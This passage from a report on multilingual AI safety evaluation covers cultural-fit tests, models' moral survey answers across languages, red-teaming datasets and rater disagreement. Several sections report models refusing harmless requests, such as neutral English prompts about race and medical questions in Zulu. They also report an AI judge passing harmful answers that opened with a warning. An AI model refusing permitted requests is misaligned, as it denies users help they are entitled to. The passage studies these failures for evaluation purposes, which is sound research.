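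A test can also check a fixed minimum and local variation together. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of child safety, researchers wrote rules for each country about matters such as family, school and privacy. They checked each rule against universal requirements for child safety, so that custom could not excuse harmful advice. An AI model then used the rules to score the cultural fit of the answers.

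Earlier work had only part of this design. The Aya red-teaming dataset of 2024 contains harmful prompts that people wrote in eight languages, each labelled "global" or "local". SafeWorld, also from 2024, has 2,775 questions about customs and laws in 50 countries, but it treats every norm as specific to a country, so it can show that a model answered a question about Indonesia poorly, but not whether the model mistook an Indonesian custom for a universal duty.

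### Models that answer opinion surveys

People disagree far more about divorce and euthanasia than about murder, so researchers have tested whether a model's moral opinions change with the language of the question. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from two large international surveys of values. Each question asks how far an action, such as cheating on taxes or having an abortion, can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the surveys' own wording in each language, asked every question ten times, and compared the model's average answers with those of people in each country.

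The model's answers changed with the language, but the changes did not consistently follow national opinion. The answers matched national opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between Western countries and the rest of the world than survey responses did, which the researchers describe as moral convergence.

This convergence depended on the subject. GPT-4o-mini condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex differed much less between countries than people's answers, and stayed close to the range typical of Western countries. Its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's did.

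These results come from one small, older model, and the finding on political violence rests on a single question. The team also didn't tell the model which country it was answering for. It therefore gave identical answers for Egypt and Tunisia, where the surveys were in Arabic, regardless of how much Egyptians and Tunisians disagree.

Similar answers across languages are sometimes appropriate. A shared minimum standard would lead a system to condemn bribery in every language. But few people would include a verdict on divorce in such a standard, and a model that gives similar verdicts in Hindi and Swedish may be presenting one region's range of opinion as everyone's. It could instead describe what people think and leave the verdict to them. GPT-4o-mini couldn't do this because it was instructed to answer the question without comment.

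The best-known earlier dataset is GlobalOpinionQA, which researchers at Anthropic built from international opinion surveys. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), their main finding was that the model's answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked the model to take another country's perspective, its answers moved closer to opinion there, but sometimes reflected stereotypes.

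To look for a cause, Kazemi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 94 survey questions as a citizen of a particular country would, in 21 combinations of country and language, and had native speakers check the wording. The model made more than five times as many errors in the languages with the least online text as in those with the most. The amount of online text accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4o was less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo for some well-resourced languages, especially American English, so the change was not purely an improvement.

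Their definition of an error is also stricter for countries with low averages. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average. If a country's average is 2 out of 10, an answer of 3 is wrong, but if the average is 8, an answer of 5 is right. Countries whose people give low numbers will therefore seem harder for a model to imitate.

An AI system's answers can closely match a country's survey results and still break a minimum standard, because most people there may favour something the standard forbids. Surveys are more useful for checking a system's answers to questions the standard leaves open.

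### Refusing harmless requests

A system that refused every request would prevent misuse but help no one, so Lee and colleagues paired each harmful request with an innocent one that used similar words. They found that models that refused more of the harmful requests often refused more of the innocent ones too. They also cite another Korean test in which HyperCLOVA X, a model tuned for Korean, was the hardest to misuse but also refused the most.

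AI systems sometimes serve English speakers worse than speakers of other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. About three-fifths of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". It seems to have reacted to particular English words rather than to their meaning. Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language.

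For medical questions, the pattern can reverse. *HealMed* (2026) gives refusal rates for four models in nine languages, based on 400 responses per model in each language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of requests overall, or about 16 in 3,600, but eight of those refusals were in Zulu and six in Swahili, with none in English or German. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about twice in all, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A patient asking GPT-4o about cancer in Zulu could therefore have been refused an answer despite the model's low average refusal rate, though the risk was small and has since become smaller.

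Other studies have found mixed results. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that older models refused to rewrite hateful text in harmless words much more often in Spanish than in Chinese. According to *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), models that handle both images and text gave unsafe answers and refused harmless requests slightly more often in less-resourced languages. *PowerBench* cites a study in which refusals of harmless prompts did not differ clearly between English and African languages. Developers have to test each model, since they can't infer its behaviour from the language alone.

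Testers also have to distinguish a refusal from a failure to understand. Choi and colleagues found that several national models rarely produced harmful answers because their replies were often irrelevant or incoherent. They looked safe, but might become dangerous once their language skills improved.

Medical questions and neutral prompts are harmless everywhere, so they don't test cases like that of the woman in Uruguay with her cannabis plants. For that, researchers would need requests that are lawful in one country and illegal in another, and would count a refusal as a failure only where the request is lawful. They would also have to tell the system where the user is, because Spanish is also spoken in countries with stricter laws.

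### Who decides what counts as a breach

Every failure rate depends on someone deciding which answers are unacceptable. In the Cantonese part of the joint exercise, the translator for Canada's institute wrote the prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but the raters judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did.

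Most researchers now use an AI model to judge responses, because human judges are slow and expensive. In the joint exercise, the model's verdict differed from the human one for 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Often a response began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the model accepted it because of the warning. These error rates are as large as the gaps between languages that the institutes wanted to measure, so Vij and colleagues used the human verdict wherever the two differed.

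Human raters disagree too. Choi and colleagues employed two native speakers for each country. Each pair gave the same answer to yes-or-no questions at least 92.7% of the time, but agreed only moderately when rating items on a scale (a kappa of about 0.5). All the raters had university degrees, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show what people in their countries without degrees think.

Averaging or discarding raters' disagreements can conceal them. Suppose raters from several cultures judge 1,000 answers. They all accept 900, all reject 20 and split over the other 80. If researchers discard the disputed answers, they will report a failure rate of 20 in 920, or 2.2%. If they count every disputed answer as a breach, the rate is 10%. Publishing both figures and saying which raters objected would be more honest, since a minority may have noticed something the others missed.

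Raters sometimes disagree because they understand an answer differently. If American raters think softened language misled a Korean patient about her scan, and Korean raters think it informed her, the Korean raters' interpretation should count for more. But if both groups think the answer would leave her wrongly believing she is healthy, testers should record a breach of the rule against deceiving patients, even if some raters think the answer was kind.
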